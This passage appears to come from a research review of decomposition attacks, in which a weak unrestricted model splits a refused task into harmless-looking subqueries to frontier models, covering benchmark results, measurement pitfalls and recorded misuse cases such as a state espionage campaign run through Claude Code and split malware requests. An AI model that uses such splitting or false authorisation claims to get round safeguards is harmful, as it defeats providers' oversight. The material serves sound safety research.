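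C = {t ∈ B ∩ R_f : S_raw(f, t) = 1, S_aligned(f, t) = 0, S_harness(m, t) = 0},

where R_f is the set of tasks that f refuses under the added prompt, and each S is 1 if that condition solved task t and 0 if it didn't. The share of the gap closed is then

U = Σ S_assist(m, f, t) / |C|,

with the sum running over the tasks in C. In words, U is the number of candidates that the weak model solves with help, divided by the number of candidates.

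The weak model scores zero on these tasks by construction, so U is the uplift on the candidates alone. The uplift over a whole benchmark is smaller. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 tasks in CyBench. The weaker Gemma-4-31B had solved 18 of those with only the harness, which left 14 candidates, and it solved eight of them with GPT-5.5's help. Its score therefore rose by 57 percentage points on the candidates but by about 19 on the whole benchmark.

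CyBench consists of security competition exercises in which the solver has to recover a hidden string. BountyBench uses known flaws in real software projects, and the solver has to produce an attack that works on the flawed version but fails once the project's fix is applied. The four weak models had been altered so that they no longer refuse.

| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 |
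|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

The percentages for the two frontier models are not comparable, because each model produces its own list of candidates. On tasks that were on both lists, the choice of frontier model often made little difference. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved the same six CyBench tasks with either. On BountyBench it closed none of its 35 gaps, but these cover only 22 separate tasks, because all 13 Opus candidates were also GPT-5.5 candidates and are counted twice.

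Some of the successes may be due to luck, because the weak model got more attempts at tasks it had already failed. If it can solve a task unaided in one attempt out of five, it will fail three attempts in a row 51% of the time, which makes the task a candidate. It will then succeed at least once in three further attempts 49% of the time, even if the frontier model's answers are useless. Russinovich and colleagues ran the harness-only condition before choosing the candidates, then ran only the assisted condition on them. Repeating the harness-only condition on the candidates would have shown how much of the gain was luck. Luck alone would not explain the large differences between weak models, although a model that had narrowly failed a task would benefit from it most.

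### Why the weak model's planning is the bottleneck

The two Gemma models show how much the attack's success depends on the weaker model. Both failed the same 14 CyBench tasks alone. When they could ask GPT-5.5 for help, the larger model solved eight of those tasks and the smaller solved none. The smaller model's two successes were on tasks the larger one had solved without help. This suggests that a weak model lacks more than good answers, since otherwise the smaller one should have gained at least as much.

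A frontier model can't determine from a subquery alone whether it is the right question to ask. The weak model has to identify missing information, request it, check the reply and fit it into the rest of the work. In the office example, an employee who doesn't realise that a new office needs a building permit might ask about canteen menus instead, and the assistant's correct answers would bring them no closer to knowing the city.

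Russinovich and colleagues compared the records of Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B on one BountyBench task. The models are almost the same size, used the same software, and could ask the same two frontier models for help. Gemma first examined the project's files itself. It then asked three questions, each about its current problem, and tested the replies before moving on. It solved the task whichever frontier model it asked.

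Muse asked far more questions, 18 to 27 in each of its three attempts with Claude Opus 4.8. It kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and Opus replied that it had no such files. Muse also went on asking about matters it had already settled. Muse failed all three attempts with each frontier model. A long run of such questions would also give a provider more to notice if it monitored a user's requests together, as Russinovich and colleagues recommend.

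This is one task, and the two models differ in training as well as in planning. Opus also refused 19 of Muse's questions outright, so refusals may explain some of the failure. Some further evidence suggests that using help well is a separate skill from working alone. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks with only the harness, but with GPT-5.5's help Gemma solved three of its nine candidates and Qwen solved none. Three successes are too few to settle this, though they are consistent with the comparison between the two Gemma models.

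Poor planning is a weak long-term safeguard. The largest open-weight models are much bigger than the four tested, and Russinovich and colleagues expect them to plan better and make better use of a frontier model's answers, though they didn't test this. Larger models would also solve more tasks alone, so there might be fewer tasks where a frontier model's help made the difference, even as the attacks became more capable.

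### Who refused the security tasks

In the security tests, the frontier model's refusals came from a prompt the researchers had added. Without that prompt, the model solved every candidate task when asked directly, so an attacker with ordinary access could have requested the whole task without using the weak model. On the 14 CyBench candidates for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.5, direct requests solved all 14 and capability laundering solved eight.

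Russinovich and colleagues present the prompt as a tool for measuring whether splitting a task recovers an ability that a model withholds. This requires knowing that the model has the ability, which a provider's real refusals would hide. The prompt also applied to every question from the weak model, so the frontier model had the same instructions when it answered the parts as when it refused the whole task. This is a sound way to test whether a policy against a task also stops help with its parts, and the results show that it often doesn't. They don't show how well the attack would work against a provider's own defences, which can include more than instructions to the model. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers that block some security requests to GPT-5.5, and relaxes them for defenders it has vetted.

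The word "raw" is also a little misleading, because the providers' safeguards remained on in that condition, and safeguards can affect scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model beats its predecessor on most security tests without safeguards, but performs about as well as its predecessor when they are on.

In the Microsoft experiments, Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 43 CyBench tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of another Anthropic system card, reports a perfect score for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 35 CyBench tasks. The tasks and software differed, so safeguards may not explain the difference. But if safeguards did stop Opus 4.8 from solving some tasks, the candidate rule excluded those tasks. They would have been the most informative, because the provider's own safeguards would have been withholding the ability to solve them.

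### The biology scores

In biology, GPT-5.5's own safeguards blocked the harmful requests, so it scored 0 out of 100 on them even without the added prompt. Russinovich and colleagues therefore could not establish what it would have been able to do, so they had no list of candidates and no gap to close. Instead, they compared average scores over 200 answers in each condition. The weak model was Gemma-4-31B, and the frontier models were GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.3.

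| Condition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 62.3 |
| Weak model with harness | 75.3 |
| Weak model with harness and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| Weak model with harness and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |

The whole attack gained 20.8 points over the weak model alone. The harness accounted for 13.0 of those points, and consulting a frontier model added the other 7.8. Comparing only the first row with the last two would have made the frontier models' contribution look more than twice as large as it was.

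Even the 13.0 points are hard to interpret, because the harness gave the weak model context from the judge's scoring rubric as well as instructions for splitting the task. That context could raise the model's score without making its answer more useful. The assisted runs had the same context, so the 7.8 points don't have this problem.

Another limitation is that Grok-4.3 was both a consultant and the judge, and a model may rate text more highly when the text draws on its own answers. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the average score was the same with GPT-5.5's help. However, only a different judge could show whether it affected the comparison between the two consultants. A human expert wrote the rubrics and reviewed the answers, which helps, but Grok-4.3 still assigned the scores.

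An answer that scores well on such rubrics could still contain an error that makes it useless. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted serious mistakes in good answers about chemistry to test a rubric that counted technical keywords. The score fell for only 10.5% of the mistakes. A method that had a model compare each answer with reference answers, part by part, caught 50.9%. The biology rubrics were more elaborate than keyword counts, so these rates don't carry over to them directly.

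Russinovich and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of the text's quality, not of whether anyone could carry out what it describes. By that measure, consulting a model that had refused the direct requests improved the answers, and it helped more when the questions resembled ordinary science.

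## Scoring reassembled outputs across separate sessions

DecompBench and the Microsoft study both graded the completed task instead of the replies used to complete it. But a good grade can come from the frontier model's answers, the attacker's own weak model, luck or a lenient grader, so a test needs controls to tell these apart.

### Building the test

Suppose a tester wants to know how much the office assistant helps people discover the firm's secrets. The tester writes 40 puzzles like the one about the new office, each with four possible cities and one right answer. A weak unrestricted model plays the attacker. It writes the subqueries, sends them to the assistant, reads the replies and names a city.

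The tester has to send each subquery in a new session. In a shared conversation, the assistant might recognise what the questions have in common, or its earlier replies might make it more compliant, as in gradual escalation. With agents, the tester also has to decide what carries over from one session to the next. Kothamasu and colleagues restored the whole environment before each new task, but not between the subtasks of one task.

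*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measured how much separate sessions matter by giving coding agents 199 jobs, each split into three routine-looking work tickets that together leave a security hole in a web application. The agents first handled each ticket in a new session, then all three in one continuous conversation, where they could refer back to earlier tickets. The attack success rate was lower in the continuous conversation, by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4.

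So the attack kept most of its success even when the agent could read all three tickets. Steinberg and Gal write that the shared conversation closed about half the gap between split and direct requests at the median, but their own figures suggest less. For these four agents, the only ones that also received direct requests, the drops come to between 4% and 35% of the gap.

The tester also fixes how many calls each attack may make to the frontier model and accepts only one final answer per puzzle, because repeated tries alone can produce a success.

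The weak model also has to work through the same puzzles without the assistant. Invented results for the 40 puzzles might look like this:

| Condition | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, asked directly | 0 | 0% |
| Weak model, asked directly | 10 | 25% |
| Weak model, answering its own subqueries | 14 | 35% |
| Weak model, with the assistant answering the subqueries | 30 | 75% |

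Uplift is the attack rate minus the weak-model rate, here 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points. The third row shows that 10 of those points come from the weak model working through the subqueries on its own, and the other 40 come from the assistant's answers. The first row is the wrong baseline because an attacker who meets a refusal can still guess, so subtracting it would overstate the uplift as 75 points.

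The attacker has to be the same model throughout. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the researchers attacked Claude Fable 5 with one open-weight model and, some months later, Fable 5.1 with a newer one. They point out that this compares target-attacker pairs, so a difference in scores may not reflect a difference between the two Claude models.

### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

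Brown and colleagues built a test along these lines, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), and have since revised it. Stateful defences keep a record of a user's earlier requests. The test needed new questions because WMDP, the multiple-choice set Glukhov and colleagues used to test their attack, was unsuitable for studying refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions without refusing.

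A BSD question must be too difficult for weak models, safety-trained frontier models must refuse it, and a strong model that doesn't refuse must be able to answer it. The last criterion excludes questions on which every attack would fail because nobody could answer them.

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult, producing 4,800 candidates. Brown and colleagues kept the 4,042 on which three strong models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) chose the same answer. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of those. The final filter kept questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, leaving 50 biology questions. An appendix instead reports 7,500 candidates in three batches, of which 57 survived before the researchers removed seven near-duplicates. About 1% of candidates survived on either count.

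Each attack could make up to twelve calls to the frontier model per question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subqueries and drew the conclusion. In a second variant of the decomposition attack, the model that wrote the subqueries was also trained to split harmless questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its third column shows the best of four jailbreaks.

| Frontier model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter |
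|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Decomposition stands out on GPT-5, which answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly but 48.3% of the subqueries. No jailbreak did well against it. On the other six models, the ordinary version of the attack scored below the best jailbreak. The version with the trained splitter beat the best jailbreak on o3 and GPT-4o, matched it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored slightly lower on the remaining three. Picking the best of four jailbreaks after the fact slightly favors the jailbreaks, but an attacker could also try several.

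This pattern makes sense because a successful jailbreak gets the attacker an answer to the actual question, which is more useful than answers to related ones. Splitting helps most when the model resists jailbreaks. o3-mini hardly needed attacking, since it answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Only the two Claude models had to refuse a question for it to enter the set, so "refused by frontier models" is much more accurate for some target models than for others.

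### Scores below chance

The BSD questions have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. GPT-5 scored 1.3% on direct questions because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. This score is a fair description of what the model gave the attacker, but a poor estimate of what the attacker could have achieved without the model.

With the trained splitter, the attack on GPT-5 scored 49.3 points above direct questioning but only 25.6 points above random guessing. Brown and colleagues also ran the whole attack with Qwen2.5-7B answering the subqueries itself, which corresponds to the third row in the office table. This scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of subqueries and which splitter wrote them, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same subtraction leaves 13 to 18 points of the 43-point gain over direct questioning.

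Refusals also distort the comparison with jailbreaks. In a decomposition attack, the weak model always picks an answer, even when the frontier model has refused every subquery. A failed jailbreak scores zero, although a sensible attacker would then guess. Even if all the jailbreak's wrong answers on GPT-5 were refusals, guessing on them would have raised its score from 18.7% to at most 39%. Decomposition would still lead with 50.6%, but its lead could shrink from 32 points to as little as 12.

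### Whether splitting itself raises the score

Language models often do better when they spend more computation on a question, and a decomposition attack makes many calls. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, Brown and colleagues applied the same attack to WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answered without refusing. Accuracy was lower when Mixtral-8x22B drew a conclusion from GPT-4.1's answers to related questions than when the attacker asked GPT-4.1 directly.

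This is good evidence against extra computation as a general explanation. It also shows that splitting has a drawback, so it is only worthwhile when asking directly is not an option. The control does not show how much of the BSD score comes from the frontier model, because it used easier questions (WMDP) and a different weak model to draw the conclusions. The runs in which Qwen2.5-7B answered its own subqueries are better evidence of the frontier model's contribution.

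Uplift also depends on the attacker's weak model. Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with larger open-weight models:

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 88% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 81% | 47 points |

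GPT-5 added nothing for an attacker who already had Qwen3-235B. The large uplift for Llama is misleading for the same reason as the direct scores above. Brown and colleagues note that refusals lowered Llama's score when it worked alone, and an attacker could remove those refusals with modest retraining. Llama with its refusals intact is therefore a poor baseline for an unrestricted weak model.

An attacker can also look things up. Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained weak models on a frontier model's harmless answers, ran two controls to test whether the improvement came from the frontier model. In one, the weak model wrote its own training material by the same procedure. In the other, it was trained on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of textbook text, compared with 9.7 million from the frontier model. The textbook control approximates what an attacker could get from public information,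 and BSD has no equivalent. If BSD let the weak model search the web before answering, it would probably show a smaller uplift, at least on questions about published facts.

### Answer keys, and who writes them

BSD uses an answer key, the simplest kind of grader. A key establishes whether the attacker ended up with the right answer. It also lets a tester separate getting no answer from getting a wrong one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) does this for jailbreaks. It takes only the questions a jailbroken model answered and compares its accuracy U_jail with U_base, the accuracy of the same model before the researchers taught it to refuse:

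jailbreak tax = (U_base − U_jail) / U_base.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The same approach would suit decomposition, where an attack can fail because the model refused the subqueries or because the weak model drew the wrong conclusion from good answers.

A key's main weakness is that it can be wrong. No expert wrote the BSD key. Brown and colleagues treated agreement among three strong models as a stand-in for correctness, which is risky because models' mistakes are not independent. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement than that, particularly between models that were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed picked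 the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Some older evidence supports trusting agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the official key. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But agreement among 36 models is a stronger check than agreement among three, and people wrote those questions, whereas a model wrote the BSD ones.

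The later BSD filters could also concentrate the errors. If the answer key is wrong, a weak model that knows the right answer is marked wrong, and the last filter keeps questions that weak models get wrong. If 2% of the 1,227 questions that reached this filter had a wrong key, that would be about 25 questions. The filter kept only 50, so in the worst case half of the final set would reward agreement with a shared misconception.

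The answer key is unlikely to be badly damaged. Across ten models, BSD scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with performance on other biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. A badly damaged key would probably have weakened that relationship. The correlation can't rule out some errors in the key, though, because more capable models share more of their mistakes. Fifty answers are few enough for a biologist to check.

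### Fifty questions are not many

Each BSD question is worth two percentage points. The margins that Brown and colleagues print beside their scores are mostly two to three points, and they seem to measure how much a score varies when the same 50 questions are asked again, not how much it would vary with 50 different questions. Even if every question gave the same result each time it was asked, a score near 50% would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, from the choice of questions.

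The gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is about three and a half such standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. We can conclude almost nothing from the smaller differences in the table. Even the 17-point gap between the attack on GPT-5 and the best run of the weak model alone is less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. Comparing the two conditions question by question would be more precise, since both used the same questions.

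*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual error bars, which assume a large number of independent results, are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. BSD's cybersecurity set has only 15. If a weak model got none of them right, the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero, while an exact calculation would allow a true success rate of up to 22%. Brown and colleagues report a modest uplift on this set, smaller than in biology, partly because the frontier models refused fewer of the questions to begin with.

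### Running the result

When the finished task is a program, a tester can run it. Steinberg and Gal wrote a script for each of their 199 jobs that tries to exploit the vulnerability in the running application. They kept a job only if the exploit failed after one ticket and after two, but worked after all three. This test directly confirms that the harm comes from combining the tickets, which can't be confirmed with an answer key or a judge's opinion of the text.

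Nine agents left an exploitable hole in 53.3% to 85.9% of the jobs, and refused only twice in all the runs. When four of the agents received each job as one request, they left a hole in 0% to 20.4% of the jobs. The two Claude models mostly refused these requests, while the two GPT models mostly wrote a secure version. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded the secure code as compliance.

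Scorers still have to decide whether to count results that don't run. Gemini 3 Flash broke the application in 13 jobs. Its success rate is 70.4% without those jobs and 65.8% with them. The second figure suits a test of finished tasks, since an attacker can't use an application that won't start.

Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful exploits by hand and confirmed all of them. A verdict of "secure" is weaker evidence, because it only means that one exploit failed. The success rates also apply only to the jobs that passed screening, about half of roughly 400 candidates. The most common reason for rejection was that the exploit did not work reliably. The test has no weak-model baseline, so it doesn't measure uplift. An attacker able to plan the three tickets might have been able to write the code too.

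Executable checks are also good at exposing pieces that don't fit together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, screened 491 synthetic programming tasks. Two commercial models refused every task when given it whole. A local model with its refusals removed then split each task into one request per component and sent each request once, on its own. The finished program passed all its tests in 262 cases, or 53%. The other 229 tasks were dropped because a component or the assembled program did not work.

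Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker who has received every component from one who has a working result. A provider deciding what to block may be safer counting the first case as a successful attack, since the attacker could repair a faulty component, but a measure of uplift should count only working results.

### Expert rubrics

Many harmful tasks have no single right answer and produce nothing that can be tested by running it. For these tasks, an expert can grade a plan or an analysis against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. The expert can then check whether the important parts are present and make sense together, and give credit for partial progress.

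Scoring fails when the rubric measures something other than usefulness. Kaunismaa and colleagues used planted mistakes to show that an answer can contain all the expected terms and still be useless. Even careful human labels may not measure usefulness. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated how far a model complied with a harmful request, and their instructions allowed them to mark a reply as harmful even if its code would not run. That is reasonable for studying refusals but unsuitable for measuring uplift, because an error in the joined answer may make it useless to the attacker.

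Agreement between experts also depends on the question. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three experts on 100 exchanges, but they only had to judge whether a jailbreak had worked. Judging whether a plan would work is harder. The experts should also not know which answers had a frontier model's help, since they might expect those to be better.

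### Model judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. It can grade thousands of open-ended answers consistently, but different judges can give very different results on the same answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. *Precision* is the share of replies flagged by the judge that people also labeled harmful, and *recall* is the share of replies people labeled harmful that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

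| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the task | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

People rated 45% of the replies harmful. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better judges would probably miss fewer harmful replies.

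Automated judges are especially unreliable on replies produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four specialised judges did little better than chance on a set of such replies, half of them harmful. The set was hard because another automated judge had already flagged every reply in it. One attack, which keeps generating replies until a judge flags one, appeared to be the most successful but was the least successful after correction for false alarms. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

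It might seem that a judge's errors would cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. They do so only in part. If TPR (the judge's recall) and FPR (the share of failures it passes) are the same in both conditions, then

measured uplift = (TPR − FPR) × true uplift.

A true uplift of 50 points would appear as about 41 with the trained classifier in the table and as 8 with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. These errors shrink the measured uplift but can't produce one when there is no true uplift.

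A judge that favours a frontier model's style can produce a measured uplift where there is none. Suppose the attacker succeeds on 20% of tasks with or without the frontier model's help, and the judge passes every real success. It also passes 10% of the failed answers that the weak model wrote alone, but 30% of the failed answers that draw on the frontier model's polished text. The measured scores are then 28% and 44%, a false uplift of 16 points. To detect this, people would have to label a sample from each condition and compare the judge's error rates, because a single accuracy figure for the whole test would not show the difference.

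## Task splitting in recorded misuse

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the attacker's goal, but people who investigate real misuse have to infer it from the requests. Their reports show that attackers do split tasks to get past safeguards, but seldom show how much the splitting helped. Many attackers also lied about their purpose, and some of the pieces should have looked suspicious on their own.

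### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Their software then used Claude to carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

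The software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of progress and combined the results of several sessions. The group used more than one account, but Anthropic doesn't say how the group divided the work among them.

The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Companies do pay such firms to try to break into their systems, so this story could have made even an undivided intrusion look acceptable. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, but its shorter summary of the case mentions the small tasks first and the false story second. Neither account describes the results of using one method without the other, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

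Splitting the attack into smaller tasks may have hidden less from the agents than it seems. Claude did some of the splitting, so at least one agent must have received a larger task to split. Other agents sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and documented the progress of the whole attack. These tasks would look harmless only to someone who already believed the claim that the work was defensive testing.

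Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, but outsiders can't verify the number because the company names none of the targets. People still approved the main steps and had to check Claude's work, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic first reported a peak of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

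### Refused requests that came back in pieces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In three of them, most of the requests looked more ordinary than the project they served:

| Operation | What the requests covered | Sessions and accounts | Concealment | Outcome established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
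| Spying tools aimed at people in Iran | Parts of malicious software and web pages, presented as web development | Later, smaller sessions; accounts in 16 one-person organisations | None described beyond the splitting | Tools built and tested, but no live operations through Claude |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Parts of the guidance software | Many sessions, with several Claude instances in different roles | Hid the goal and the product | One field test, which appears to have failed |
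| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches | One account | Hid the real buyers from suppliers | Documents and enquiries; deliveries not confirmed |

Anthropic reported a false claim of authorisation in the espionage campaign, but not in any of these three cases. The evidence of intent to evade safeguards is stronger in some of the three than in others.

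The Iranian case is the clearest, because the same operator made both openly malicious requests and split ones. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The operator then broke the work into smaller pieces, and Anthropic found that its safeguards performed less consistently on these. The company doesn't give a refusal rate for the pieces, so readers can't calculate how much the splitting helped. Some of the pieces, such as a counterfeit login page, would look suspicious to most people, so Claude's compliance with those may have been an ordinary mistake that a better safeguard would have caught.

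The Yemeni group divided its work across sessions so that none would reveal the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Within hours of a failed test, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon. Claude's contribution is hard to judge because the group already had relevant expertise and hardware, and had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

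Anthropic describes the Russian buyer's requests as "individually mundane". That is true of a price enquiry, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read just one of those briefings would have understood the purpose.

In a case much like the Iranian one, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian-speaking criminal had used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malicious software. ChatGPT refused direct requests, so the operator asked for components instead. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as calling the requests it observed "otherwise innocuous". OpenAI inferred that the users had "likely" put the results to malicious use elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. The models could still have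 saved an attacker time.

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which the accounts were most clearly separate. Another Russian-speaking malware developer used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. It's hard to think of an ordinary reason to work that way.

### Logs that attackers left behind

The cases above all come from the companies whose models the attackers used. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, instead used logs that attackers' own AI tools had saved and the attackers had failed to protect. Talos's *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) describes people who split risky work across sessions and files to get past safeguards. Talos judged this effective but doesn't report how many people tried it or how often it worked.

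Hephaestus is a set of tools that can run an attack without supervision, from the first search for weaknesses to lasting control of a system. It divides the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent receives the whole objective. Talos found that its operators had broken into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign of a model refusing.

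Talos calls the division of work the core of the evasion. But the operators had also worded the instructions to avoid refusals, so splitting alone doesn't explain the evasion. The design also doesn't prove that they divided the work mainly to deceive the model. Developers give legitimate agents narrow roles too, and the DecompBench results suggested that splitting makes a task easier even when there is nothing to refuse.

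Another set of logs belonged to someone looking for security flaws under a *bug bounty*, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find and report them. The researcher had given the model a fixed series of steps, from exploring the systems to writing the report, and had listed which systems were off limits. The model helped produce more than 40 findings, and Talos concluded that the researcher appeared to be legitimate. A provider reading one step from this project and one from Hephaestus might not be able to tell which had the system owner's permission.

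Talos often couldn't tell either. One Portuguese-speaking operator left 64 sessions of security testing. Some evidence, including a report attributed to a security company, pointed to paid consultancy. But the operator had also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target.

Many attackers didn't need to split their tasks. Talos found that claiming to own a system was often enough to get a model's help. One operator, after meeting refusals, switched to a model without safeguards, which carried out the requests.

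Other attackers worked in steps without any apparent plan to hide the goal. A beginner who claimed to be testing equipment at home asked for one change after another to a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model's replies began to include objections as the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied a basic version of the tool. Someone who doesn't know how to program has to work like this anyway, asking for a piece, trying it and coming back with the next problem.

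### The Las Vegas questions

On January 1, 2025, an active-duty US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died by suicide. Six days later, police released separate factual questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, purchases and the law.

Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped the suspect plan the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion (*Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack*, ABC News, 2025). He also said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given information already publicly available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

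Both statements can be true, because an answer can help the person who reads it and still add nothing to what a web search would have found. The list of questions isn't enough to estimate the uplift, which depends on what the soldier could have learned from a search engine in the same time. A chatbot may be quicker, because it collects facts from several places and answers follow-up questions. But he was a master sergeant in the Special Forces, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, and may already have known some of the answers.

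It is also doubtful that this was a decomposition attack. Police described a series of questions, and mentioned neither a refused request that he then broke up nor a false claim of authorisation. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that he asked the questions over about an hour, which doesn't suggest much effort to keep them apart. People planning almost anything ask about the parts one at a time. The case does show that separate factual questions can serve a violent plan, but questions typed into a search engine could do the same.

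### How far the cases can be generalised

Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. A case therefore has to pass two filters before the public hears of it: the provider has to detect it, and then decide to publish it. If T operations split their tasks, the provider detects a share d of them, and it publishes a share p of those it detects, the number of published cases is

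N = d × p × T.

Suppose a provider detects ten cases and publishes five. If it detects half of all such operations, there were 20, but if it detects one in a hundred, there were 1,000. The published reports give the number of published cases, but nobody knows the detection rate, so the reports can't show how common splitting is.

The same filters distort the apparent success rate, though it's unclear in which direction. The 2025 espionage campaign was eventually detected because of its sustained activity, but someone who needed only six answers would have attracted less attention. Reports may therefore miss small, successful attacks. But a provider looking for notable cases will also leave out many failed attempts, which makes attackers look more successful than they are.

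Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample includes many less remarkable cases, but still only those that Anthropic detected. The Talos logs don't depend on a provider's detection, but they over-represent careless attackers, since a careful one would not have left the logs exposed. Splitting appears in both Anthropic's reports and the Talos logs, so the way either group finds its cases is unlikely to explain it. Neither source supports an estimate of how often splitting happens.

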